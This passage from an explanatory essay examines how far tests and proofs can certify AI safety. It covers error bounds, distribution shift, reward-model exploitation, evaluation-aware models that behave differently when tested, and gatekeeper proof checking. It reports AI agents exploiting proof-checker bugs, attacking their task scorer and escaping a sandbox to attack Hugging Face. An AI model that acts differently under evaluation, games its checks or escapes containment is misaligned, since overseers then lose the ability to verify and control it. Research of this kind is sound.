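Bazinet and colleagues use a safer method to bound the error of the unmodified network. They train a second, simpler model, for which a good bound exists, and measure how often the two give different labels on pictures that neither has trained on. The original can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or the two disagree, so its true error is at most the sum of those two rates. The resulting bounds were 1.79% for handwritten digits, against a test error of 0.50%, and 17.36% for the CIFAR-10 pictures, against 5.84%. For these bounds, the simpler model was trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, without compression. With compressed models, the bounds were 3.45% and 35.06%. The method's main advantage is that measuring disagreement needs no labels, since engineers who had labels for the same pictures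 could simply test the original on them.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a language model's error by counting the internal features the model uses instead of its weights. It reports bounds of 14.84 bits for GPT-2, barely better than guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97. The GPT-2 bound became vacuous when the calibration set shrank from 200,000 to 32,000.

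The most useful recent result bounds how often a model completes a task correctly rather than its next-token loss. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, on problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries whose answers a program can check. They first trained a large update to the model without limiting its size, then trained a tiny update to imitate the result and rounded its 3,984 numbers to five possible values. The final updates could be stored in 3,426 to 7,987 bits. For an update of 7,726 bits and 456,285 mathematics problems, the simple formula adds about 7.7 points to the measured error rate. Their full lower bounds on accuracy, which also allow for randomness in the model's answers and for scoring only a sample of the problems,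 are 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

K is so small here because it excludes the four billion original weights. Excluding them is valid only if they don't depend on the sample. Some of the problems come from collections, such as the MMLU exam questions, that were public years before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If Qwen's developers trained it on them, the 7,726 bits leave out whatever it had already memorised, and the proof no longer applies. Someone with access to Qwen's training data could check this. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid the problem by counting every weight.

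### How far these quantities are from safety

Most of the language-model bounds limit next-token loss, which has little to do with safety. A model that accurately predicts the text of a fraudulent email has a low loss on it. The mathematics would work just as well if a mistake were defined as "gave dangerous instructions", provided someone could label the sample reliably. Zhu and colleagues could bound accuracy because a program can check whether a sum is right, but no comparable program exists for most of the behaviour that worries people.

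Rare disasters are another difficulty. A bound within 6 percentage points of a model's measured accuracy is good by the field's standards, but it can't distinguish a system that never does anything disastrous from one that does so once in a thousand uses. An average can also hide a disaster, because one terrible answer in a million hardly changes it.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

A test on fresh cases gives a much tighter bound than training data does, because the model was fixed before anyone drew the cases and K drops out. If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes 10,000 i.i.d. tests without a failure is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound after 10,000 clean tests is about 3 failures in 10,000. After n clean tests the bound is about 3/n, so supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million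 clean tests. Bazinet and colleagues point out that the binomial calculation used here gives the tightest possible bound. The 95% describes the method, not the system. It means that any system with a failure rate above the bound had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

The figure holds only if engineers use the tests once. If they try 1,000 versions of the system on the same 10,000 cases and keep one that passes, they have to divide the 5% among 1,000 candidates, and the bound rises to about 10 in 10,000. Repairing a system after each failure and rerunning the same tests has a similar effect, but the candidates are harder to count.

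The bound also depends on both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Independence fails if the 10,000 tests are really 100 situations, each reworded 100 times. If all the rewordings of a situation succeed or fail together, the evidence amounts to 100 tests and the bound is about 3%. Engineers can largely prevent this by drawing cases at random from a large pool. Lotfi and colleagues rightly note that these draws are independent even if documents in the pool resemble each other. But the bound then applies only to that pool. Their document bounds apply to text like that in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and users may type something different.

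That question belongs to the other part of the assumption, that the source is the same in testing and in use. Suppose 1% of the inputs in deployment come from a region nobody tested, and the system may fail on all of them. As with the hospital's unfamiliar letters, the worst case is a weighted sum:

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103, or 1.03%.

The untested region contributes about 97% of the 1.03% bound. Running a million tests instead of 10,000 would reduce the tested region's contribution a hundredfold, but the bound would fall only to 1.0003%. The money would be better spent finding out what the untested 1% consists of.

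Engineers can compare incoming cases with the test cases only once the system is in use. Its use also causes some of the differences between them, as users learn what it can do and give it new kinds of work, and attackers search for inputs on which it fails. In the worst case, the system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently, so no choice of test inputs would help.

### When the source changes

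Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the sample and the source of cases in use. Theorists have proved bounds that allow for it, but each replaces the i.i.d. assumption with another. The simplest assumes that the right answer to each case stays the same and that no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in testing. The error can then grow at most k-fold. No finite k exists if some kind of case occurs in use but never in testing.

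Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound of this kind for systems that choose between two labels. For any model h in a chosen class,

error on new source ≤ error on old source + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often a pair disagrees on old inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones. λ is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new sources that any single model in the class achieves, and h* is the model that achieves it. On the new source, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often there than on the old source, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these quantities gives the bound.

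Engineers can estimate D from new inputs without any labels, but the estimate is often too large to be useful. If the class contains two models that agree on all old inputs and disagree on all new ones, D is 1 and the bound is trivial. This is a serious problem for large neural networks, which can usually tell two sources apart. λ is harder to estimate, because that requires correct labels from the new source. Suppose the hospital's letters stay the same, but a new policy reverses which of two labels is right for 5% of them. D is zero because the inputs haven't changed, but λ is at least 5% because no model can be right under both policies on those letters. Engineers couldn't detect this from the unlabelled letters.

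With labelled cases from the new source, the model can be tested on that source in the ordinary way. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this case that doesn't depend on the model's size, as is true for any model fixed before the test. They trained a model in one of their four subjects and applied the bound to its results in another. Nine of the twelve combinations gave a bound above the original model's accuracy. Training on database queries didn't carry over to mathematics, where the bound was 4 points below the original model's accuracy. These measurements are useful, but they require someone to know what the new source is and to collect labelled cases from it.

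Training can also cause the shift. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores a system's outputs roughly as people would, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. A generalization bound for the reward model covers outputs like the ones that people judged, but the second stage moves the system towards high-scoring outputs, whether or not they resemble the judged ones.

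Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly on a scale from 0 to 1, except for one worthless kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 training examples and scores 1. The model's average error is only 0.0001. If every other answer scores lower, a system trained to maximise the score will give the worthless answer every time. Its regret, the gap between the best achievable true reward and its own, will be close to 1 if a nearly perfect answer was available.

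Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a system with high regret. They also proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but how low depends on how well the data cover what the system might do. In the example, the error would have to be below 0.0001, far lower than the bounds from training data can establish. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original system, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible. Collecting fresh human judgements on the new outputs helps, though further training against the corrected reward model can move the outputs again.

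## What tests cannot establish

An error bound based on tests fails if the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalised this problem as a theorem about identifiability. A property is identifiable if the available observations are enough to determine it. Other theorists have used results about computation to argue that no procedure can verify an AI system's safety, even if it can read the system's program. All of these impossibility theorems also rely on assumptions.

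### Systems that agree on every test

Santos-Grueiro represents a set of tests by the conversations that testers could have with the system while running them. The number of possible conversations is finite because every test ends. A hypothesis about the system, θ, specifies how it would behave in any conversation by giving the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each response a, where h is the conversation so far and z is any other information available to the system. The system is evaluation-aware if its responses depend on z and z is statistically related to whether a test is under way. The system doesn't have to understand what a test is, since z could be a phrase in the instructions or the tidy formatting of test questions.

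Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. Tests can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. The theorem assumes that the tests are finite and that some of the hypotheses considered let behaviour depend on z. It also assumes that two hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree in all the tested conversations but disagree in some others. The tests therefore can't distinguish θ from θ′.

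The probability of a test conversation is the product of the probabilities of the testers' messages and the system's responses, averaged over z. The testers' messages don't depend on the hypothesis, and the responses have the same probabilities under θ and θ′ by assumption. Every test conversation is therefore equally likely under both, and so is any score that testers compute from the conversations. Passing the tests narrows the system down only to a class of systems that respond to them with the same probabilities.

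Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a shortcut when it doesn't. Another always avoids lava. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.008% of the time and the second 0.009%. In deployment, where only half the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 48.4% of the time and the second 0.024%.

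In a demonstration with a real language model, a version of Llama-3.2-3B output a harmless label, either "refuse" or "comply". When told in a fixed set of instructions that it was being evaluated, it output "refuse" for every unseen prompt. When told in another set that it was deployed, it output "comply" every time. Testers who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen a system that always refuses.

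However, the effect depended on the particular words in the instructions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). Two thirds of its outputs contained neither label, and all but one of the rest were "refuse", whichever situation the instructions described. Testers who varied their wording would soon have noticed something odd. Santos-Grueiro claims only that such systems can exist, and the demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

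### Why the alternative deserves attention

Assuming that θ and θ′ agree on every test comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof doesn't depend on evaluation awareness. It applies equally to a pocket calculator, since a calculator can get any finite set of sums right and still get an untried one wrong. Philosophers of science have long known that finite observations fit more than one theory. A theorem that only repeated this would be true of every system, so we would learn nothing specific to AI from it.

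Evaluation awareness matters because it could make θ and θ′ differ across most of real use. Engineers can test a calculator on a random sample of the sums people enter, and a common fault will probably appear. If a system responds to a cue that is present in every test and absent afterwards, the untested share of real use is 100%, and so is the error bound. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a related 2026 preprint, considers triggers for bad behaviour that are rare in tests and common in use. If such a trigger occurs in one test in 100,000 and half of all real cases, 10,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of including it.

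How worrying the theorem is depends on how probable θ′ was before testing. Suppose engineers think their training method has a 60% chance of producing a system that behaves well everywhere, a 39% chance of one that misbehaves in tests and in use, and a 1% chance of one that behaves well only in tests. If the tests reliably catch the system that misbehaves everywhere, a clean result raises the probability of good behaviour everywhere to 60/61, or 98.4%. The tests achieve this by ruling out the system that misbehaves everywhere, while the odds between the other two remain 60 to 1, as the theorem requires. If the engineers had started with 30% for the good system and 31% for the one that behaves well only in tests, the same result would raise the probability of good behaviour everywhere to only 49%.

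Taking θ′ seriously therefore requires evidence about what training produces. It isn't enough that a neural network could implement θ′, because large networks can implement an enormous range of behaviour. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the argument assumes that no inductive bias (a tendency of the training method to favour some solutions) determines behaviour outside the tests. Good behaviour everywhere may be simpler to learn than good behaviour with exceptions, which would favour θ. But training rewards a system only for what it does in training, so the reward can't favour θ or θ′ if they behave identically there.

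### Evaluation awareness in current models

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 language models to classify transcripts from a collection of 413 evaluations and 333 real interactions. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

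These scores are somewhat uncertain. The choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, and every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use. The real transcripts came from public sources and may differ from a developer's own traffic. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, but this assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

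Even an AUROC of 0.89 is well short of the perfect agreement on tests that the theorem assumes. A system that relied on such a judgement would sometimes mistake a test for real use and misbehave during it. To have even a 5% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests, it could misbehave in at most about 3 tests in 10,000, so it would have to misbehave only in cases that tests almost never resemble. AUROC doesn't measure how many real cases are like this. There could be many, since a model working for days inside a company's computer systems sees much that testers would find hard to fake.

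Santos-Grueiro also proves a bound for imperfect cues. Let I be the information, measured in nats, that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If tests and real cases are equally common, I is at most 0.69, and the probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). When I is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.2, and when I is zero, there is no difference.

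This is a safety guarantee and is more useful than the impossibility theorem, but its assumption is hard to satisfy. Keeping the difference below one in a thousand requires I to be at most 0.0000005. The transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 judged fall far short of this. Its AUROC of 0.89 implies that, at some threshold, the percentage of tests it flags must exceed the percentage of real cases it flags by at least 53 points, so √(2I) is at least 0.53. Testers can show that observations reveal a test by finding a model that can tell it from a real case, but if every model they try fails, a better one might still succeed.

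Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate behaviours. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that visible signs of evaluation awareness stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) could distinguish test-like from deployment-like contexts.

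Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently because they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity while it ran, a technique called steering, to make it less likely to mention that it was in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

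It is therefore unsafe to assume that testing does not affect behaviour. The steering result is the strongest evidence against that assumption, though it comes from an artificial intervention and covers only some scenarios. None of these findings shows that a particular model would behave very differently in use, so they leave θ′ as only a logical possibility for that model.

### What the computational theorems quantify over

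Rice's theorem, from 1953, also limits what someone can learn by reading a system's program instead of testing it. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has that property.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates its argument with a gatekeeper who decides which programs an AI assistant may run. One rule forbids programs to open a safe. For any computation, someone can write a program that carries it out and then opens the safe. That program obeys the rule exactly when the computation never finishes. A gatekeeper who could judge all such programs could therefore identify every computation that never finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

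Rice's theorem means that every procedure fails on some program, but another procedure may succeed on that same program. A program that prints "hello" and stops never opens the safe, and proving it takes one line. The theorem does not rule out a proof for every program that anyone wants to run. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, concludes that results of this type deny "100%-guarantees for security". This is too strong if it refers to individual programs, and the survey also warns that implicit assumptions limit how far some of the theorems apply.

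Some programs are very hard to judge. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying that this program never opens the safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove since the eighteenth century. But a gatekeeper can refuse to run the program.

For any given set of sound certification rules, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rules cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be wrong, and because the rules are sound, none exists and the safe stays shut. Anyone who trusts the rules can conclude from this argument that the program is safe, so even here the obstacle is specific to one set of rules.

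In simulations, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs. Of those whose status was known, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running programs for 128 steps caught all of these. This suggests that hard cases are rare among random programs, but an AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper wouldn't write random programs.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network of fixed size, because the computation always finishes. But verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved when they introduced Reluplex. No method can therefore be fast on every network and every property unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This result is again about the worst case, and verifiers now routinely solve the ACAS Xu problems. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an even harder worst case for one type of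 transformer, but acknowledges that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

### The 2026 preprints on alignment

Several recent papers apply these theorems to alignment, meaning whether a system does what people intend. The 2026 papers by Santos-Grueiro, Pérez-Acle, Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita are preprints that have not been peer reviewed, so their inferences need checking.

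Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (certifying every aligned one) and tractable (finishing in time polynomial in the system's size) all at once. For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. Agarwal also derives from Rice's theorem that verification is undecidable for systems that can run any program, but notes that deployed language models don't strictly qualify because their context windows and numerical precision are limited.

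Agarwal then claims that a separate statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so an aligned and a misaligned system might differ only on inputs the verifier didn't try. The paper's example undermines this claim. Each system is a threshold θ that outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite list of inputs separates all the aligned thresholds from all the misaligned ones. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and a verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast.

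The statistical barrier therefore requires the further assumption that the verifier has access only to outputs, which makes the result similar to Santos-Grueiro's. The experiment that Agarwal presents as confirmation doesn't support the barrier. It used interval arithmetic, an incomplete method, and certified a network with 32 hidden neurons on at most 49% of the region in question. A complete verifier could probably determine whether a network this small satisfies the property. The network may also have violated the property somewhere, since its measured accuracy was only 95%.

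*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can run any program and modify itself without limit. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment, but uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification.

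Lasting certification is possible for some systems that keep changing what they compute, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes otherwise. For example, a program could add 1 to its input today, rewrite itself to add 2 tomorrow, and continue in this way, without ever including an instruction to open a safe. A short proof shows that it will never open the safe. The theorem rules out one algorithm that works for all self-modifying systems, but leaves open whether a useful and very general system could have such a proof.

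Peer review doesn't reliably prevent this kind of overreach. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a journal article, uses Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. An interpreter that can run any program is as expressive as a computer can be, and some questions about what it will do are undecidable. But if the interpreter has no way to send a command to a safe, it is easy to prove that it will never open the safe.

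### Three replies and their assumptions

One reply is to restrict the class of systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), later published in a journal as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary models, and that engineers can still build systems from parts and operations with proven properties. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, the question is decidable, because someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs. But even for prompts of 125 characters, stored as 1,000 bits, there are about 10^301 inputs, far too many to check one by one.

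Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run a "judge" program on each output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every final output meets the judge's standard. The guarantee protects people only if that standard is right, and Melo and colleagues name defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

Restriction also reduces usefulness. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper does not need to classify programs perfectly if a checkable list includes every program it must allow and excludes every forbidden one. In a study of tiny machines, a simple list that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Anyone relying on this approach must assume that the list accepts the systems people need. Researchers who design systems to be provable make the same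 assumption.

Another reply is to inspect the system's internals. Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't cover this because it concerns only behaviour. In the threshold example, inspection means reading one number, but with a language model, researchers must assume that they have found the internal features that control its behaviour and that these features play the same role in deployment. A probe that detects when a model is aware of being evaluated doesn't by itself show how the model would behave without that awareness.

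*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that the steering worked because they knew how the model behaved with real users. Testers of an unfamiliar model would have to assume that its steered behaviour resembles its behaviour in real use.

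The remaining reply is to make only a probabilistic claim. This avoids the demand for certainty, but the probability still depends on assumptions. An error bound assumes that the tests resemble real use so closely that the system has almost no information to distinguish them. A calculation like the one that gave 98.4% assumes a prior probability for test-dependent behaviour, and clean tests can't correct the odds between a good system and one that behaves well only in tests.

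Impossibility theorems, like safety theorems, are thus conditional. A theorem of the form "if A, then no method can do this" applies to a system only if A holds for it. Citing Santos-Grueiro's theorem against a particular model therefore requires evidence that its training could plausibly have produced test-dependent behaviour, and anyone who trusts the model because it passed its tests needs evidence that this is unlikely.

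## Safety proofs relative to a model of the world

A proof can cover situations that no tester tried, including those in which a system would behave differently because nobody is testing it. Robustness certificates do this, but they cover only the network's output. When a network advises pilots on avoiding collisions, whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the pilots respond to the advice and how quickly the aircraft turn. A proof about such outcomes needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, which researchers call a world model.

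In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued that developers of safety-critical or very capable AI should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees, and that tests alone can't provide them. They use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean a family of approaches that try to provide such guarantees with proofs about a world model.

### Specification, world model and verifier

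The proposal has three components. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by limiting how many accidents of a certain kind may happen per year. The world model describes the effects of anything the AI might do. The verifier produces evidence that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The strongest evidence is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts, as does an estimate of that probability that is guaranteed to approach the right value with more computing time.

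A world model can give probabilities for some events and only list the possible outcomes for others, in which case the proof has to work for every outcome listed. A model of a pedestrian, for instance, could allow any path at any speed up to 3 metres per second without assigning probabilities to the paths. The definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, or else to err on the side of including too much. The safety guarantee depends on the assumption that the model meets this requirement, which no amount of experience can prove, though a single relevant effect missing from the model would refute it.

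The proof can also be about the AI's proposed action instead of its internals. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, explained this in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI can compute the action in any way, but it must submit a proof that the action meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is correct. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking. This approach might therefore not need a verifier that can handle a network the size of a large language model, which no current verifier can.

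### A thermostat with a proof

Safety proofs usually have to cover runs of unlimited length. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the standard method of finding an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step the system can take, and rules out a violation.

Suppose a thermostat reads a room's temperature once a minute, and the specification is that no reading falls below 18 degrees. In the world model, the room loses between 0 and 0.5 degrees each minute, and the heater adds 1 degree each minute it is on. The thermostat turns the heater on for the next minute if the reading is below 19 and off otherwise. The first reading is between 18.5 and 20. The invariant is that every reading stays between 18.5 and 20.

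1. The first reading is in the range by assumption.
2. If a reading is in the range, so is the next one. With a reading of 19 or more, the heater is off, so the next reading is at least 19 − 0.5 = 18.5 and at most 20. With a reading below 19, the heater is on, so the temperature rises by between 0.5 and 1 degree, to at least 19 and less than 20.
3. No reading in the range is below 18.

Therefore no reading falls below 18. The proof has only two cases, but it covers every pattern of heat loss the model allows, for as long as the thermostat runs.

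If someone leaves a window open and the room loses 1.2 degrees a minute, the readings after 20 are 18.8, 18.6, 18.4, 18.2, 18.0 and 17.8. The room is too cold, even though the proof is still correct.

The specification holds even if the loss is twice what the model allows. If the loss can be as high as c degrees a minute, for any c from 0.5 to 1, the same argument shows that readings never fall below 19 − c. At a loss of 1 degree, the lowest possible reading is therefore exactly 18, which still meets the specification. Above 1 degree the heater can't keep up, and a steady loss of even 1.01 degrees would eventually take the temperature below any limit. The engineers would do better to publish the theorem with a bound of 1 than with 0.5, since it is equally well proved and the owner can learn from it how much loss the system can tolerate.

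Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how uncertainty about the world model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong in any given step with probability at most ε, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose that each minute there is a one-in-a-million chance that the room loses heat faster than the model allows. The guarantee then holds with probability at least 99.86% for a day, but only 59% for a year. Reaching 99% for a year requires ε to be about 1 in 52 million, or one such minute in a century.

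The proof doesn't give a value for ε, so someone has to estimate it by observing rooms. The rule that n trials without a failure support a failure rate of about 3/n applies here too. Showing that ε is as low as 1 in 52 million would take about 300 years of readings without a bad minute. A thermostat company could collect these from 300 similar houses in one year, but nobody could do the same for a system that is the first of its kind.

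Dalrymple and Ammann therefore want a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted, and a simpler backup system that takes over if they disagree. The thermostat could have a second heater that comes on whenever the temperature drops faster than the model allows. This wouldn't always work, because if the window opens when the reading is 19, the first abnormal reading is 17.8, which is too late. Raising the switching point from 19 to 20 would keep the first abnormal reading at 18.8 or above and give the second heater time to act. But this assumes a loss of 1.2 degrees, not 5. A monitor replaces the assumption that the model is right with the weaker assumption that it won't go badly wrong faster than the backup can respond.

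Ammann describes a design that makes proofs easier by pairing an advanced controller with a simpler backup. Rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely, the verifier only has to prove that a couple of steps ahead, the system will still be in a state from which the backup could rescue it. If the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over. Most of the proof then concerns the backup, which is easier to prove things about.

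### Four conditions for relying on a proof

Kang and Kim identify four conditions that must hold before a safety proof accepted by a computer means that a deployed system is safe. The proof itself does not establish any of them. The verifier must be sound, so that it accepts only genuine proofs. The mathematical theory in which the proof is written must be consistent. The definitions must express what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system.

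Consistency is the least worrying assumption. If the theory is consistent, anything it proves never happens does in fact never happen in the model, even if the theory proves false statements of other kinds. Suppose a theory proved that the thermostat never allows a reading below 18, although some permitted sequence of heat losses leads to 17.9. Working through that sequence is a finite calculation, and any reasonable theory can prove the result of a finite calculation. The theory would therefore also prove that the reading can reach 17.9, which would make it inconsistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust is unavoidable. But as Kang and Kim point out, every proof in the theory relies on this one assumption, and mathematicians have been studying it for a century.

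The assumption that the verifier is sound recently failed for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. Citing Lean's release notes, Kang and Kim report that version 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug that someone found with help from an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI reported after AI systems had searched for them. An OpenAI agent used one of these to prove "False" in two different ways. Any statement can be proved from "False", so a kernel with this bug could be made to accept a proof that an unsafe system is safe.

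A bug like this is unlikely to spoil a proof that someone wrote in good faith. But in the gatekeeper design, an untrusted AI writes the proofs, and it could try to get an action approved by looking for a bug in the checker instead of a proof. Kang and Kim describe a similar case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the program that scored their tasks before they attacked anything else.

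There are good remedies, though. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one. They also worked from an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. A false proof would have passed only if every checker had wrongly accepted it. These precautions seem a reasonable minimum for a gatekeeper that controls something dangerous.

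No proof checker can tell whether the definitions are right. The thermostat's specification is obviously flawed, because a heater that never switches off also meets it, so a controller that overheats the room would still have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published several hundred mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The catalogue of those proofs includes one about the Riemann zeta function, and Kang and Kim note that its review status is listed as unchecked. Lean checks that the statement in the file is a theorem, but people still have to read the definitions to find out whether it is the statement that mathematicians care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean organisations certified the statement as well as the proof. That was feasible because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century,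 whereas "causes no harm" has no short, agreed formal statement.

The fourth condition has no counterpart in pure mathematics, because mathematical objects are not deployed. Kang and Kim illustrate it with the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The sandbox's software package registry had limited outside access. On Kang and Kim's reading, OpenAI had tested the sandbox as if the registry could only fetch packages, when it could also be made to send requests to other servers. The agents got out through the registry, and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face.

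That sandbox had no safety proof, so the incident isn't an example of a failed guarantee. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same model of the registry would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. This is more troubling than the open window because agents trying to get out will search for places where the model and the system differ, whereas nobody opens a window to defeat the proof. With such agents, the ε in the formula above may have little to do with how often the model was wrong before they arrived.

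### What verified software has achieved

Formal proofs work well for software whose environment is mostly other software. The best-known examples, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, have a good record in the parts that the proofs cover. Those proofs took experts a very long time, which is why so little software has them.

AI is now reducing the work these proofs require. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes a project that Anthropic carried out with Theorem, a verification company, and presented in October 2026. Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's model Claude turned these tests into formal specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries don't crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed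 the proofs. They concern the compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

The attempt to prove the libraries safe also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived years of testing. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzz test would be very unlikely to find it, but a proof has to cover every input size, so someone trying to write one gets stuck on the bug. Verification is therefore useful even to people who doubt the final guarantee.

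Anthropic says that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into its proof, and that the work so far applies to single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment. Most phones and servers use other processors, so the machine code they run isn't the code in the proofs. A library that never crashes can also still return wrong answers. Claude wrote both the specifications and the proofs, but the specifications came from existing tests, which helps preserve the independence that gives a proof its value.

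The gap is larger when software controls something physical. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but does not guarantee a successful landing.

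### Objections and replies

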